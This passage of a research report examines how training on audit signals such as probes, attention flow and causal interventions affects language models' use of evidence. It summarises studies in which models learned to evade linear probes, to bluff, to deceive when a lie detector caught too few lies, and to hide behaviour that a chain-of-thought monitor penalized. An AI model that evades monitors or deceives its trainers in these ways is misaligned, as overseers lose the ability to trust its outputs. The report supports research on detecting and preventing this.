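Several differences could explain why RLFR avoided the same failure. Its correction probe was trained on about 490,000 labeled corrections, including many failed ones, and the original Gemma screened out empty responses. RLFR also used a learning rate one-tenth as high and a stronger penalty for moving away from a reference model. The probe's design may also matter. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) cites Gupta and Jenner's finding that models learned to evade linear probes but not probes that use attention, as RLFR's do.

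### Whether a probe still works after training

Wehner and Fritz tested whether probes remain useful as detectors after a developer uses them to train a model. They trained linear probes to detect toxic responses in Gemma-3-1B, then used the probes in two kinds of training.

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Wehner and Fritz generated five responses from the original model and used the probe to pick the least and most toxic. The probe therefore read only the original model's activations. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model on toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss, with gradients passing through the model's own activations:

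loss = language-modeling loss + λ × probe's toxicity score

They measured the AUROC of the probes used in training, of held-out probes, and of new probes that they trained afterward.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
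| Fine-tuning, no probe penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The difference was clearest within DPO, where toxicity stayed much easier to detect when probes chose the preference pairs than when a text classifier did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on pairs chosen by a probe favors preserving the features that the probe reads.

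Preference training (DPO) also kept the training probe more accurate than fine-tuning did, at 0.977 against 0.942 with one probe. We would expect this from the difference between a frozen copy and live gradients. But the loss under fine-tuning was small, and a new probe reached 0.973. On held-out and new probes, fine-tuning with one probe did slightly better than DPO with one probe.

These results give only weak reassurance about live gradients. The probe penalty lowered the toxicity rate after fine-tuning by only three responses in a test of 100, from 38 to 35 percent, so it may have put little pressure on the model. Each condition had one training run, and Wehner and Fritz describe the results as noisy. Toxicity is also easy to see in the text, unlike a hidden failure to use evidence. In work on lie detectors, preference training has produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the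 setup.

A probe can keep ranking examples well while its scores become misleading. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied models that learned to bluff during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A probe built before this training was supposed to give positive scores to problems with a derivable answer and negative scores to the rest. In ten runs, its AUROC after training was between 0.92 and 0.99. But its average score for problems without a derivable answer had become positive, between 2 and 13, so the original cutoff no longer worked. A developer who keeps using a probe after training has to recheck its calibration as well as its AUROC.

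In a related test, RLFR's reward probes chose among 32 corrections by the trained model. The share of hallucinations resolved was almost the same whether the probes read the trained model's activations (55.3 percent) or the original model's (55.5 percent). Goodfire presents this as a sign that training did not undermine the probes.

This kind of test is informative only if training has changed the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) left several reinforcement-learning models out of its main study because their activations were almost identical to those of the original models, so a probe would be expected to work on both. RLFR's training also kept the model's predictions close to the original's, so this may have been only a mild test of its probes.

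### Factuality and evidence use need different labels

A factuality probe can use only the information in the activations it reads. RLFR therefore rewards claims that the frozen copy of Gemma seems to represent as true. If Gemma is confident in a false claim, the probe may miss the error. The questions came without documents, so the 58 percent reduction does not show that the model learned to base its answers on evidence.

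The capital of Germany example shows how the two goals differ:

| Answer | Where the answer came from | Reward for factuality | Reward for evidence use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Document | High | High |
| Berlin | Memory | High | Low |
| Bonn | Document with an error | Low | High |

A factuality probe could discourage a model from using new evidence. Suppose a document correctly names Ito as a company's new director, but the frozen copy learned in training that the director is Ng. If the probe mainly reflects what the copy learned in training, it could give the correct answer a low score. But the copy also reads the document, which may be enough to raise the score. A developer can test this with pairs of documents that name different directors, checking whether the probe gives a higher score to whichever name is in the document.

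To reward evidence use, a developer can keep the same procedure but take the labels from a test of whether the answer depends on the evidence, as Search-G1 does. *Drop the Act* (2026) similarly uses a probe to detect written reasoning that continues after the model has settled on an answer, with labels obtained by forcing the model to answer. Training with this probe reduced such reasoning across responses of different lengths. After training, the original probe still perfectly separated such reasoning from the rest on programming problems (AUROC 1.000).

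*Drop the Act* takes this as evidence that the model had not learned to evade the probe. The check uses the same kind of forced-answer labels that define the behavior, so it could miss a fault in those labels. If forcing an early answer disrupts the model, as it did in Mendi and Bent's experiments, the probe would learn to predict the disruption as well as the dependence.

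## Building evidence use into the loss or the credit assignment

Most of the methods so far score a whole response and use the score as a reward. A developer can also work at a finer level by adding a loss term that penalizes dependence on the wrong part of the input, or by choosing which tokens get the most credit for a correct answer. The loss terms come from earlier work on small classifiers and on models that answer questions about images.

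### Penalizing sensitivity to irrelevant inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained classifiers to ignore features that a person had marked as irrelevant. Their audit signal is the input gradient, which measures how much the output changes when one input number changes slightly. The loss is

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log p_nk]² + λ₂ Σ θ²

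Cross-entropy is the standard loss for wrong answers. In the middle term, x_nd is feature d of example n, and p_nk is the probability the model gives to class k. A_nd is 1 if the feature is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The last term keeps the weights θ small.

For example, suppose a model decides whether an image shows a 7 from two features. Let x₁ be 1 if the shape looks like a 7 and −1 if not, and let x₂ be 1 if there is a gray patch in the corner and −1 if not. The model calculates

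p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In the training images, every 7 has the patch and no other digit does. The weights (1, 3) and (4, 0) both give the right answer a probability of 0.98, so their cross-entropy is the same. If a person marks the patch as irrelevant, the gradient inside the penalty is w₂(1 − 2p). Before it is multiplied by λ₁, the penalty is about 8.4 for the first pair of weights and 0 for the second. Given a 7 without the patch, the first model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.12, and the second still gives it 0.98.

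Ross and colleagues tested this on a version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added a gray patch to each image, with a shade that depended on the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 99.6 percent in training and 55 percent on the test. With the penalty on the patches, test accuracy rose to about the 96 percent scored by a network trained without patches.

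The method only shrinks gradients for irrelevant features. It doesn't enlarge those for relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Choosing λ₁ is also difficult, because a model that uses the misleading patches will score better on validation data that contains the same patches. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the penalty about as large as the cross-entropy. When λ₁ was far above that value, the network did no better than guessing.

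### Supervising attention with human marks

In visual question answering, people can mark the parts of an image that matter. For the VQA-HAT dataset, people saw blurred images and used a mouse to sharpen the parts they needed to answer each question. Three methods use marks of this kind:

- AttAlign compares the model's attention over the objects in an image with human importance scores and adds any mismatch to the loss.
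- HINT ranks image regions by the answer's gradient with respect to each region, and penalizes differences from the human ranking.
- SCR penalizes the model if a region marked unimportant affects the correct answer more than an important one does. It also penalizes the model if the most influential region supports a wrong answer even more strongly.

HINT and SCR raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points on VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which answer frequencies differ between the training and test sets. For example, "white" might be the usual answer to questions about color in the training set but rare in the test set. A model that relies on the training frequencies will do badly on the test, so the gains seemed to show that the models had learned to use the image.

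In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this explanation by reversing the human scores, so that irrelevant regions counted as important, and by using random scores. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over five runs. The model without either method scored 40.1 percent.

| Regions marked as important | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
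| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on each pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between kinds of marks were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the losses work by regularization, which stops the model from fitting the training data too closely. HINT lowered training accuracy from 84.0 to 73.9 percent, and SCR lowered it to 75.9 percent. On VQAv2, where the answer frequencies do not change, both lowered validation accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 percent.

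The next experiment used a loss with no marks. On 1 percent of the training questions, this loss pushed the score of every possible answer toward zero, including the right one. The trained model scored 48.9 percent on VQA-CPv2, about the same as HINT and SCR.

HINT and SCR relied on the right regions more often with relevant marks than with irrelevant or random ones. But even with relevant marks, the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for only 29.8 percent of HINT's correct answers and 19.8 percent of SCR's. Neither the accuracy gain nor the lower loss was good evidence that the answers depended on the marked regions.

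### Better supervision and better marks

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, replied with a method that combines four objectives:

- Give the right answer when only the important regions are visible.
- Give every answer the same probability when only unimportant regions are visible.
- Keep the gradients for unimportant regions small, as in the earlier penalty.
- Match the model's importance scores to the marks.

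They repeated the random-marks control on three datasets. The table shows accuracy on test questions with changed answer frequencies.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random regions hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS, correct marks | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Unlike HINT and SCR, VisFIS needed correct marks. Its performance fell with random marks, but that drop exaggerates the value of correct marks, because random marks can train the model to be uncertain when it can see the evidence. Hiding random regions is a better baseline, and VisFIS still beat it by 1.9 to 4.7 points.

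The gains did not come from a closer overall match between the model's importance scores and the marks. On CLEVR-XAI, the average rank correlation fell from 0.29 with ordinary training to 0.23 with VisFIS. Ying and colleagues found that a close match went with correct answers only when the importance scores were faithful, meaning that hiding the highest-scored regions changed the prediction. With faithful scores, accuracy was about 90 percent when the match was closest and about 12.5 percent when it was weakest. With unfaithful scores, the match was almost unrelated to accuracy.

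They also tested whether measures of correct reasoning, such as accuracy when only the important regions are visible, predict a model's accuracy after answer frequencies change. Ordinary test accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy after the change. Adding the reasoning measures gave 0.852, so adding them did not help in choosing a model for this purpose.

A second reply is that flaws in the data would often have made a loss term push the model toward the wrong object. The models in these studies receive a list of objects from a separate detection program, which can misidentify or miss objects. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that only 30 percent of their GQA training questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them. Marking objects by location also covered an average of 5.4 objects per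 question, but only 2.6 had the right content.

Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training data and marked objects by content as well as location. On questions with changed answer frequencies, AttAlign lowered accuracy from 43.2 to 42.3 percent with the original data but raised it from 45.4 to 46.8 percent with the corrected data. The gain was larger on test questions that came with all the necessary information, from 62.5 to 66.2 percent.

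With marks based only on location, AttAlign scored 64.0 percent on those questions, so its gain depended partly on the quality of the marks. For HINT and SCR, better marks added less than a point. This small difference is consistent with Shrestha and colleagues' results, since a method that works by regularization should not need accurate marks.

The corrections also require detailed descriptions of every training image, and they brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, which has sparser descriptions. The case for importance supervision is therefore stronger when a program generates the data and can label which evidence matters.

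### Training a network to follow a causal model

Marks identify which inputs matter but not how the model should combine them. Interchange intervention training (IIT), by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, specifies some of the steps between the evidence and the answer. It uses the same swap of internal states that researchers use to measure mediation, but trains the network on the result:

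1. Write a causal model of the task, which is a small program with named intermediate variables.
2. Assign each intermediate variable to a group of activations in the network.
3. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and copy the assigned activations from the source run into the base run.
4. Make the same swap in the causal model, and train the network to produce the causal model's output.

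Suppose the task is to add two prices, a and b, and a delivery charge, c. The causal model first calculates S = a + b and then S + c. The base invoice has a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, so S is 5 and the total is 9. The source invoice has a = 1, b = 6 and c = 8, so S is 7 and the total is 15. If we replace the base's S with the source's and keep the base's delivery charge, the total should be 7 + 4 = 11.

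A network can get both totals right without calculating S. It might store only b in the assigned activations and add a and c later. The swap would then give 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 instead of the target of 11, for a squared error of 1. Training on that target corrects this, even though the network got both invoices right. The gradient passes through both runs, so one update can change how the network calculates S and how it uses it.

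Geiger and colleagues give a similar example, a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true. It was correct for all four possible inputs, but 6 of the 32 possible swaps gave the wrong output. One update corrected all six swaps and left the ordinary answers unchanged.

The full loss is the sum over pairs of inputs:

loss = Σ over base and source of ℓ(causal model's output after the swap, network's output after the swap)

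where ℓ is an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes the usual practice of adding this to the task loss with a weight λ. It also describes a version for irrelevant inputs, where the source differs from the base only in features that should not matter. Training then teaches the network to give the same output after the swap. This has the same aim as the gradient penalty, but it tests a complete change of the irrelevant features instead of a very small one.

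### What zero loss guarantees

If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, swapping the assigned activations always has the effect the causal model predicts. In the invoice example, this means that a and b affect the answer only through S. If either also affected it by another route, the base's prices would still influence the total after the swap.

The guarantee does not show that the causal model is right. It also covers only the inputs in the loss, and developers rely on a sample because there are usually too many pairs to test them all.

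The choice of inputs is especially important for evidence use. Suppose the causal model has one variable, the capital named in the document, and every training document agrees with the network's memory. The network could set the assigned activations from memory and still have zero loss, so the answer would depend on activations that don't depend on the document. Including documents that name Bonn as the capital of Germany would expose this reliance on memory.

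Tanyel and Ayvaz found that training can inflate the effect of a swap when it learns directions inside a fixed network. In IIT, the developer chooses the location and training changes the network, so a large effect is a real property of the trained network. But training has directly optimized that effect, so the swap can't also be an independent test of evidence use.

Geiger and colleagues tested IIT on an image network, a network that follows commands in a grid world, and the language model BERT. In the image task, four handwritten digits form a square, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. If the top-left digit is a 5, the answer is the bottom-left digit, so swapping the internal state that represents the top-right digit should have no effect. In all three settings, IIT did better than both data augmentation and multi-task training, on new combinations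 of inputs and in tests that swapped internal states.

These tasks have a known structure, which a developer can write as a short program. Writing a causal model for an open-ended question is harder. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which used IIT to train models for patients with type 1 diabetes, notes that results can also vary with the choice of activations for each variable. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions, supports IIT and demonstrates the setup on GPT-2, a transformer language model.

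### Tracing the flow of attention to the answer

*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowTracer, a reinforcement learning method that gives more credit to the tokens that appear to carry information from the question to the answer. The method needs no human annotations or causal model.

It treats a response as a graph with a link from each token to every later one. The strength of a link, Wᵢₖ, is the attention that a later token k gives to an earlier token i, averaged over all heads in the middle third of the layers. Many links lead to text that has no effect on the answer, so the method calculates how much of each token's influence can reach the answer:

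h(i) = Σₖ Wᵢₖ h(k)

with h = 1 at the answer. It then rescales the links:

W′ᵢₖ = Wᵢₖ h(k) / h(i)

The new strengths of the links leaving each token add up to one. The method sends one unit of flow from the question through these links and measures how much passes through each token.

Suppose only two reasoning tokens, a and b, lie between the question and the answer. Token a places 0.3 of its attention on the question, and b places 0.6. The answer places 0.4 of its attention on a and 0.05 on b. Then h is 0.4 for a, 0.05 for b, and 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15 for the question. The share of the flow through a is 0.12 / 0.15, or 80 percent, and the share through b is 20 percent. Token b has the smaller share, even though it attends more to the question, because the answer attends so little to b.

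To test whether flow predicts influence, Dong and colleagues blocked attention to 20 percent of the tokens in Qwen3-4B's solutions to GSM8K problems and had the model continue. The answer changed in 45.9 percent of cases when they blocked high-flow tokens, 29.5 percent for random tokens, and 14.9 percent for low-flow tokens. Later tokens probably attend more to high-flow tokens, so blocking high-flow tokens may also disrupt the model more generally. Comparing them with low-flow tokens that receive as much attention would control for this.

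### How FlowTracer changes the reward's effect

FlowTracer selects the 40 percent of tokens with the most flow and multiplies their GRPO update by 1.5. The reward still depends on correctness, so high-flow tokens get a larger increase in probability when the response is correct and a larger decrease when it is wrong.

In FlowTracer, flow affects the size of an update but not its direction. If high-flow tokens are equally common in right and wrong responses, the extra credit and blame roughly cancel, so the model has little incentive to produce high flow for its own sake. By contrast, if attention itself earned a reward, the model could increase its reward by attending more to a document, even if its answer did not change. AtManRL, which also measures attention, adds its measurement to the reward.

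FlowTracer also can't favor reading over recall when every response in a group is correct, because the advantages it multiplies are then all zero.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens (short) or 8,192 tokens (long). The methods in the two middle rows give the extra credit to different tokens.

| Tokens with extra credit | 4B, short | 4B, long | 8B, short | 8B, long |
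|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.1% | 44.8% | 39.4% | 50.3% |
| Random | 37.2% | 44.7% | 39.6% | 50.9% |
| High attention | 38.6% | 47.2% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| High flow (FlowTracer) | 39.4% | 48.6% | 43.4% | 52.5% |

All of these models are from the Qwen3 family. High attention accounts for part of the gain, and tracing the flow adds another 0.8 to 2.1 points. Accuracy in Countdown, the arithmetic game, rose from 52.6 percent with GRPO to 63.2 percent with FlowTracer, and accuracy on questions from several academic subjects rose from 48.0 to 50.2 percent. Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged only 7.7 percent on its mathematics benchmarks with GRPO, gained 1.4 points.

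Accuracy depends on which tokens receive the extra credit and how much they receive. Giving it to the 40 percent of tokens with the least flow lowered the 8B model's accuracy to 37.8 percent. Multiplying by 2 instead of 1.5 lowered the 4B model's accuracy to 33.3 percent, well below GRPO. Dong and colleagues compared these settings on the same benchmarks as the main results, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new tasks.

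Some of the published comparisons also need checking because they appear to contain copying errors. On Qwen3-4B with short responses, random selection and a method based on correlations between tokens have identical scores on all five benchmarks. On Llama-3.1-8B, random selection and a method based on uncertainty also have identical scores throughout.

Much of the high-flow text is punctuation and line breaks. When Dong and colleagues gave extra credit only to high-flow punctuation and line breaks, the 4B model reached 38.8 percent, close to the full method's 39.4. Giving it to high-flow content words instead yielded 37.6 percent. These results make it harder to interpret the extra credit as a reward for particular reasoning steps, though the flow values may still be correct, since transformers can gather information at punctuation.

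The gains in accuracy also do not show that the trained models' answers depended more on their reasoning. Testing this would require running the same blocking experiment before and after training. A developer could apply the method to retrieved documents by starting the flow at the document's tokens instead of at the whole prompt. The extra credit would then go to the tokens that carry information from the document.

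### What each method needs

| Method | What the developer must know | Extra work in training | Largest model in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Which inputs are irrelevant | Differentiating the input gradient | Network with two hidden layers |
| Importance supervision | Which inputs matter | Marking evidence and comparing it with attention or gradients | LXMERT, an early image-and-text transformer |
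| IIT | A causal model and where to place its variables | A source run and a run with the swap | BERT |
| FlowTracer | Where the answer is in the response | One more pass through the model, adding 2.1 to 4.5 percent to training time | 8 billion parameters |

FlowTracer has been used on the largest models, partly because it requires little knowledge of the task. It currently needs a clearly located final answer, so it does not apply to open-ended writing. It also penalizes sound steps more heavily when they lead to a wrong answer, and Dong and colleagues suggest combining it with a process reward.

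A developer could also train only selected components of a model, as Zhao and colleagues (2025) did with neurons linked to safety. For evidence use, natural candidates would be the ten or so attention heads that Basu and colleagues found to account for most of a model's reading from a passage. Training only these heads could limit side effects, but the developer would still need a loss or reward that favors using the evidence.

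Documents that differ in one fact could make IIT practical for simple retrieval questions, because the causal model then needs only one variable. If one document says "Bonn" and the other says "Berlin", a developer could copy the activations at the changed fact from the Bonn run into the Berlin run, then train the model to answer "Bonn". Developers can already generate many such pairs with programs and language models, as Chu and colleagues did for E-CLOSURE.

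## How a model can pass the audit without sound reasoning, and how to test for it

Training on an audit signal usually raises the signal, but the model may still use its evidence badly. This can happen in three ways:

- The signal rises and behavior does not change. In Wang's medical-image audit, the evidence score rose on the training questions, but the answers depended on the images no more than after ordinary training.
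- The answer depends on the evidence, but the model reasons badly from it.
- The model's activations change, so a probe's score no longer means what it did when the developer trained the probe.

A test that only checks whether a model's answer changes when the evidence changes can miss bad reasoning. Suppose a shop's web page gives a jacket's normal price as $100 and announces 20 percent off, and a user asks for the sale price. A model can calculate 100 × 0.8 = 80, or it can treat the percentage as dollars and calculate 100 − 20 = 80. Both methods use the page and give the correct answer. If the developer changes the normal price to $50, the first method gives $40, which is correct, and the second gives $30. Both methods pass the test because both answers change, even though the second answer is now wrong.

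The three failures need different remedies. Refitting a probe can help when the activations have changed, but it doesn't help with the jacket example if the probe learns from a deletion test, because both methods pass that test.

### Four correct answers and one wrong method

GRPO can give sound and unsound reasoning the same credit. Suppose a model answers the jacket question four times, and all four answers are correct:

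| Response | How the model reached $80 | Audit score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 × 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.87 |
| 2 | 100 − 20 | 0.9 | +0.87 |
| 3 | Memory of an earlier sale | 0.3 | −0.87 |
| 4 | Memory of an earlier sale | 0.3 | −0.87 |

All four responses have the same outcome reward, so only the audit score separates them. The mean audit score is 0.6, and each score is 0.3 away from it. The sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses, is √(0.36 / 3) = 0.346, so the normalized scores are ±0.3 / 0.346 = ±0.87. Dividing by the full number of responses, as in the report's earlier examples, would give ±1.

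Cheng and colleagues use the sample version in Search-G1. They prove that when every response in a group is correct and has the same search cost, the audit score alone determines which responses gain and which lose.

Training on this group reinforces the subtraction as strongly as the multiplication. The outcome reward can correct this if the training data includes jackets at other prices, because subtraction then gives wrong answers. A bad method is most likely to persist when it gives the right answer on most of the training questions.

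Small errors in the audit can even favor the bad method. If the multiplication scored 0.85 and the subtraction 0.95, their advantages would be +0.72 and +1.00. Multiplying each audit score by a grade for the written steps would fix this example. With a grade of 0 for the subtraction and 1 for the other three, the advantages become +1.39 for the multiplication, −0.99 for the subtraction and −0.20 for each of the other two. The grade has to come from something that checks the calculation, since the audit score doesn't measure whether the calculation is sound.

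Groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, so that correctness cannot separate the responses, are common enough for this to matter. Cheng and colleagues found that Search-G1's reward still differed between responses in 47 to 49 percent of these groups on Natural Questions and in about 92 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Some of these differences came from whether and how often the agent searched, so the share of groups in which they depended on the probe for evidence use alone is probably lower.

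### Two theorems about rewards that bypass the reasoning

*BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for training models to reason about the next word in a text. The version available in 2026 includes two theorems about rewards that a model can earn without useful reasoning. Let C be the context, τ the model's written reasoning, ŷ its answer and Y the right answer.

One theorem covers answer-only rewards, which have the form g(ŷ, Y) and include the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gradient of the average reward J then has two parts:

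∇J = average of [g(ŷ, Y) × ∇ log π(ŷ | C, τ)] + average of [Q(C, τ) × ∇ log π(τ | C)]

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, and Q(C, τ) is the average reward after the model writes τ. The π(ŷ | C, τ) term trains the answer, and the π(τ | C) term trains the reasoning. If the model gives the same answers whatever reasoning it writes, Q is the same for every τ, and the reasoning term averages to zero.

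Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time regardless of its reasoning. It writes one chain of thought with probability a and another with probability 1 − a. Its average reward is 0.9a + 0.9(1 − a) = 0.9 for any value of a, so the reward does not favor either chain. Shen and colleagues conclude that some solutions earn the highest possible reward with arbitrary reasoning, even reasoning that has nothing to do with the context.

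The other theorem covers a judge that receives both the context and the reasoning and rewards the model with the log-probability of the right answer. The model writes τ from C alone, so τ contains no information about Y that is not already in C. For an ideal judge, this means

reward = log P(Y | C, τ) = log P(Y | C)

The reward is the same for every τ. For instance, a judge that can read the shop's page can work out that the jacket costs $80 and ignore what the model wrote.

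### What the theorems leave open

The answer-only theorem proves that solutions with arbitrary reasoning exist, but not that training will reach them, since training starts from a particular model and changes it in small steps. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, training with an outcome reward reduced how much answers depended on the reasoning for 19 of 40 tasks, but more than doubled it for hard competition mathematics.

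The theorems also measure only information, not computation. A chain of thought adds no information to a long multiplication problem, but a model may need to write down the intermediate results to solve it. Its reward then depends on what it writes, so an answer-only reward does train the reasoning. This may explain why the harder mathematics problems gave better results.

Similarly, the judge theorem assumes an ideal judge. A weaker judge may need the reasoning to find the answer, so the reward it gives can still vary with the reasoning. The theorem also does not apply to a search agent if C is only the question, because the retrieved documents add information. It does apply if the judge also has the documents.

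Shen and colleagues hide the context from the judge so that it cannot bypass the reasoning. Their reward is P(Y | τ), the probability that a frozen model gives to the right next word after reading only the reasoning. Information from the context can earn a reward only if the model being trained writes it in its reasoning. That model may still copy the context there, which Shen and colleagues accept, so this reward does not guarantee sound reasoning either.

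Annotators compared the reasoning of four versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 150 passages where several next words seemed plausible. For each passage, they chose the reasoning that best covered the possibilities, and could choose more than one. They chose the full BOW method's reasoning for 83 percent of the passages, the untrained model's for 48 percent, and the reasoning of a model trained with an answer-only reward for 25 percent. The result fits the theorem, but the comparison favors BOW because its prompt asked for a description of the possible words, while the answer-only model had to reason toward a single word.

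### Separating drift from gaming

A probe can lose accuracy through ordinary drift, as the model's wording and activations change, or through gaming, when the reward favors responses that the probe scores too highly. Either can happen without the model intending to deceive the developer.

A developer can first test whether the problem lies in the activations or the text. The test uses answers that do not depend on their documents, which an accurate probe should score low. The developer runs the original probe on these answers with different combinations of author and reader. The table gives hypothetical average scores for two cases.

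| Model that wrote the answers | Model whose activations the probe reads | Changed activations | Changed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Original | Trained | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Trained | Original | 0.2 | 0.7 |

In the "changed activations" case, the same text gets a higher score when the trained model reads it than when the original model does. Using a frozen copy of the original model would prevent this. In the "changed text" case, the trained model writes answers that mislead the probe even on the original model's activations, so a frozen copy would not help.

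This test does not show what caused the change, so the developer again needs a comparison model trained for just as long on the outcome reward alone. A larger rise in the model trained on the audit signal is evidence of gaming.

The distinction affects how to interpret the results in earlier sections. Search-G1's original probes fell almost to chance, but no one measured how much of the drop was due to drift. RLFR's probes stayed accurate, possibly because training changed the model only slightly.

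### When training with a lie detector produced honest models

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) of FAR.AI varied the training conditions to see which ones lead to honesty. Their dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with a set of facts, a question about them, a truthful response and a deceptive one. They count a response as deceptive if it contradicts the facts in the prompt, so their test is related to evidence use.

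Cundy and Gleave trained a linear probe to detect deception from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using 5 percent of the examples, and then used the probe to help label the rest. They scored a truthful response 1, a deceptive response that the probe caught −1, and a deceptive response that it missed 2. These scores imitate human raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless they are alerted to it. The preferred response in each pair was then chosen at random, with probabilities based on the scores. An undetected lie beat the truthful response 73 percent of the time. They report 5 percent for a detected lie, though their formula gives 12 percent.

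They used these labels to train models with GRPO or with DPO, the method that learns from preference pairs. Three of the trained models gave these results on 100 prompts:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labeling | Deceptive responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the change was abrupt. Models were mostly deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70 percent of lies, and mostly honest when it caught more than 90 percent. With DPO, deception increased gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed below 25 percent at realistic accuracy. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. In GRPO, the model generates many responses and learns which ones get the highest reward, while in DPO it trains on only one fixed pair of responses for each question.

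A strong KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from an honest reference model, also helped. Raising the penalty brought deception close to zero when the detector caught about 70 percent of lies, but its size mattered much less when the detector caught about 91 percent.

The average reward for lying doesn't reliably predict how accurate the detector has to be. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies regardless of the detector receives an average reward of 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t. An honest model receives 1, so honesty should be the better strategy whenever t is above one-third. In practice, training with GRPO required a much more accurate detector.

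Monitored models in this study learned to hide what the monitor penalized. Cundy and Gleave report that the same happened in a 2025 OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues, which used a chain-of-thought monitor to penalize a model.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90 percent of lies, training on fixed responses, a strong KL penalty, and a separate monitor that plays no part in labeling. But DPO, which trains on fixed responses, usually produces less capable models than GRPO, and developers of reasoning models tend to use weak KL penalties. A more accurate reward model also generally led to more deception when the detector stayed the same.

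The 90 percent threshold may not carry over to audits of evidence use, because the study used one dataset and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained to be honest. A developer can still estimate the comparable figure for an audit, which is how often the audit gives a low score to answers that do not depend on their evidence. If that figure is well below 90 percent, the study gives little reason to expect GRPO to be safe.

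### Testing with another kind of audit

The remaining tests apply to a model that has been trained on an audit signal. The developer should decide before training what result would count as a failure, because a bad result is easy to explain away later.

The first test should use a different kind of audit from the one used in the reward. If the reward was based on deleting documents, the developer can test the model by replacing facts. If it was based on attention or a probe, the developer can use any direct change to the evidence. The edit should change the correct answer in a known way, such as a new price of $50 that makes the correct answer $40. The developer should also edit an irrelevant fact, which should not change the model's answer.

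Checking for the new right answer matters because, as Cheng and colleagues note, a response to an edited document may reflect sound reasoning, surface copying or disruption. Their main measure on this test is the share of answers that stay the same, so a change to an irrelevant answer also improves the score.

Search-G1's TC score suggests that this may be common. A searched answer earns 1 if it matches the replacement fact, 0.6 if it changes in any other way and 0.3 if it stays the same. Search-G1's searched answers averaged 0.655 on 1,024 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA. If about 3 percent of answers stayed the same, as in the full test, only about 16 percent matched the replacement and about 81 percent changed to something else.

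The 0.655 average for searched answers is hard to reconcile with the full test, where Search-G1 scored above 0.97 on the usual TC, which also counts direct answers. For both figures to hold, more than nine in ten correct answers would have to come from memory, even though the agents made at least 2.5 searches per question. Anyone relying on these scores should check the underlying counts.

Yu and colleagues describe their sufficiency score, SR, as permissive because reasoning can score high without containing every necessary step. A low SR is therefore good evidence that the reasoning is vague, but a high SR is weak evidence that it is complete. Their stricter version removes restatements of the question, so reasoning can't score high just by repeating it, but this version still does not check each step.

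The model fails if its score on the training audit rises but it does no better on the new audit than a model trained only for correct answers. It also fails if its answers change more often without becoming right more often, or if they change as much after irrelevant edits as after relevant ones.

### Training fresh probes

If the reward came from a probe, the developer should train a new one on the final model. This requires new responses, labels from a direct test such as deletion, and separate questions for measuring accuracy. Comparing the old and new probes gives three main results:

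- Both probes are accurate. The old probe still works, though its cutoff may need adjusting.
- Only the new probe is accurate. The activations still contain the information, but the old probe no longer reads it correctly.
- Neither probe is accurate. The developer can no longer rely on this type of probe to measure evidence use in the model.

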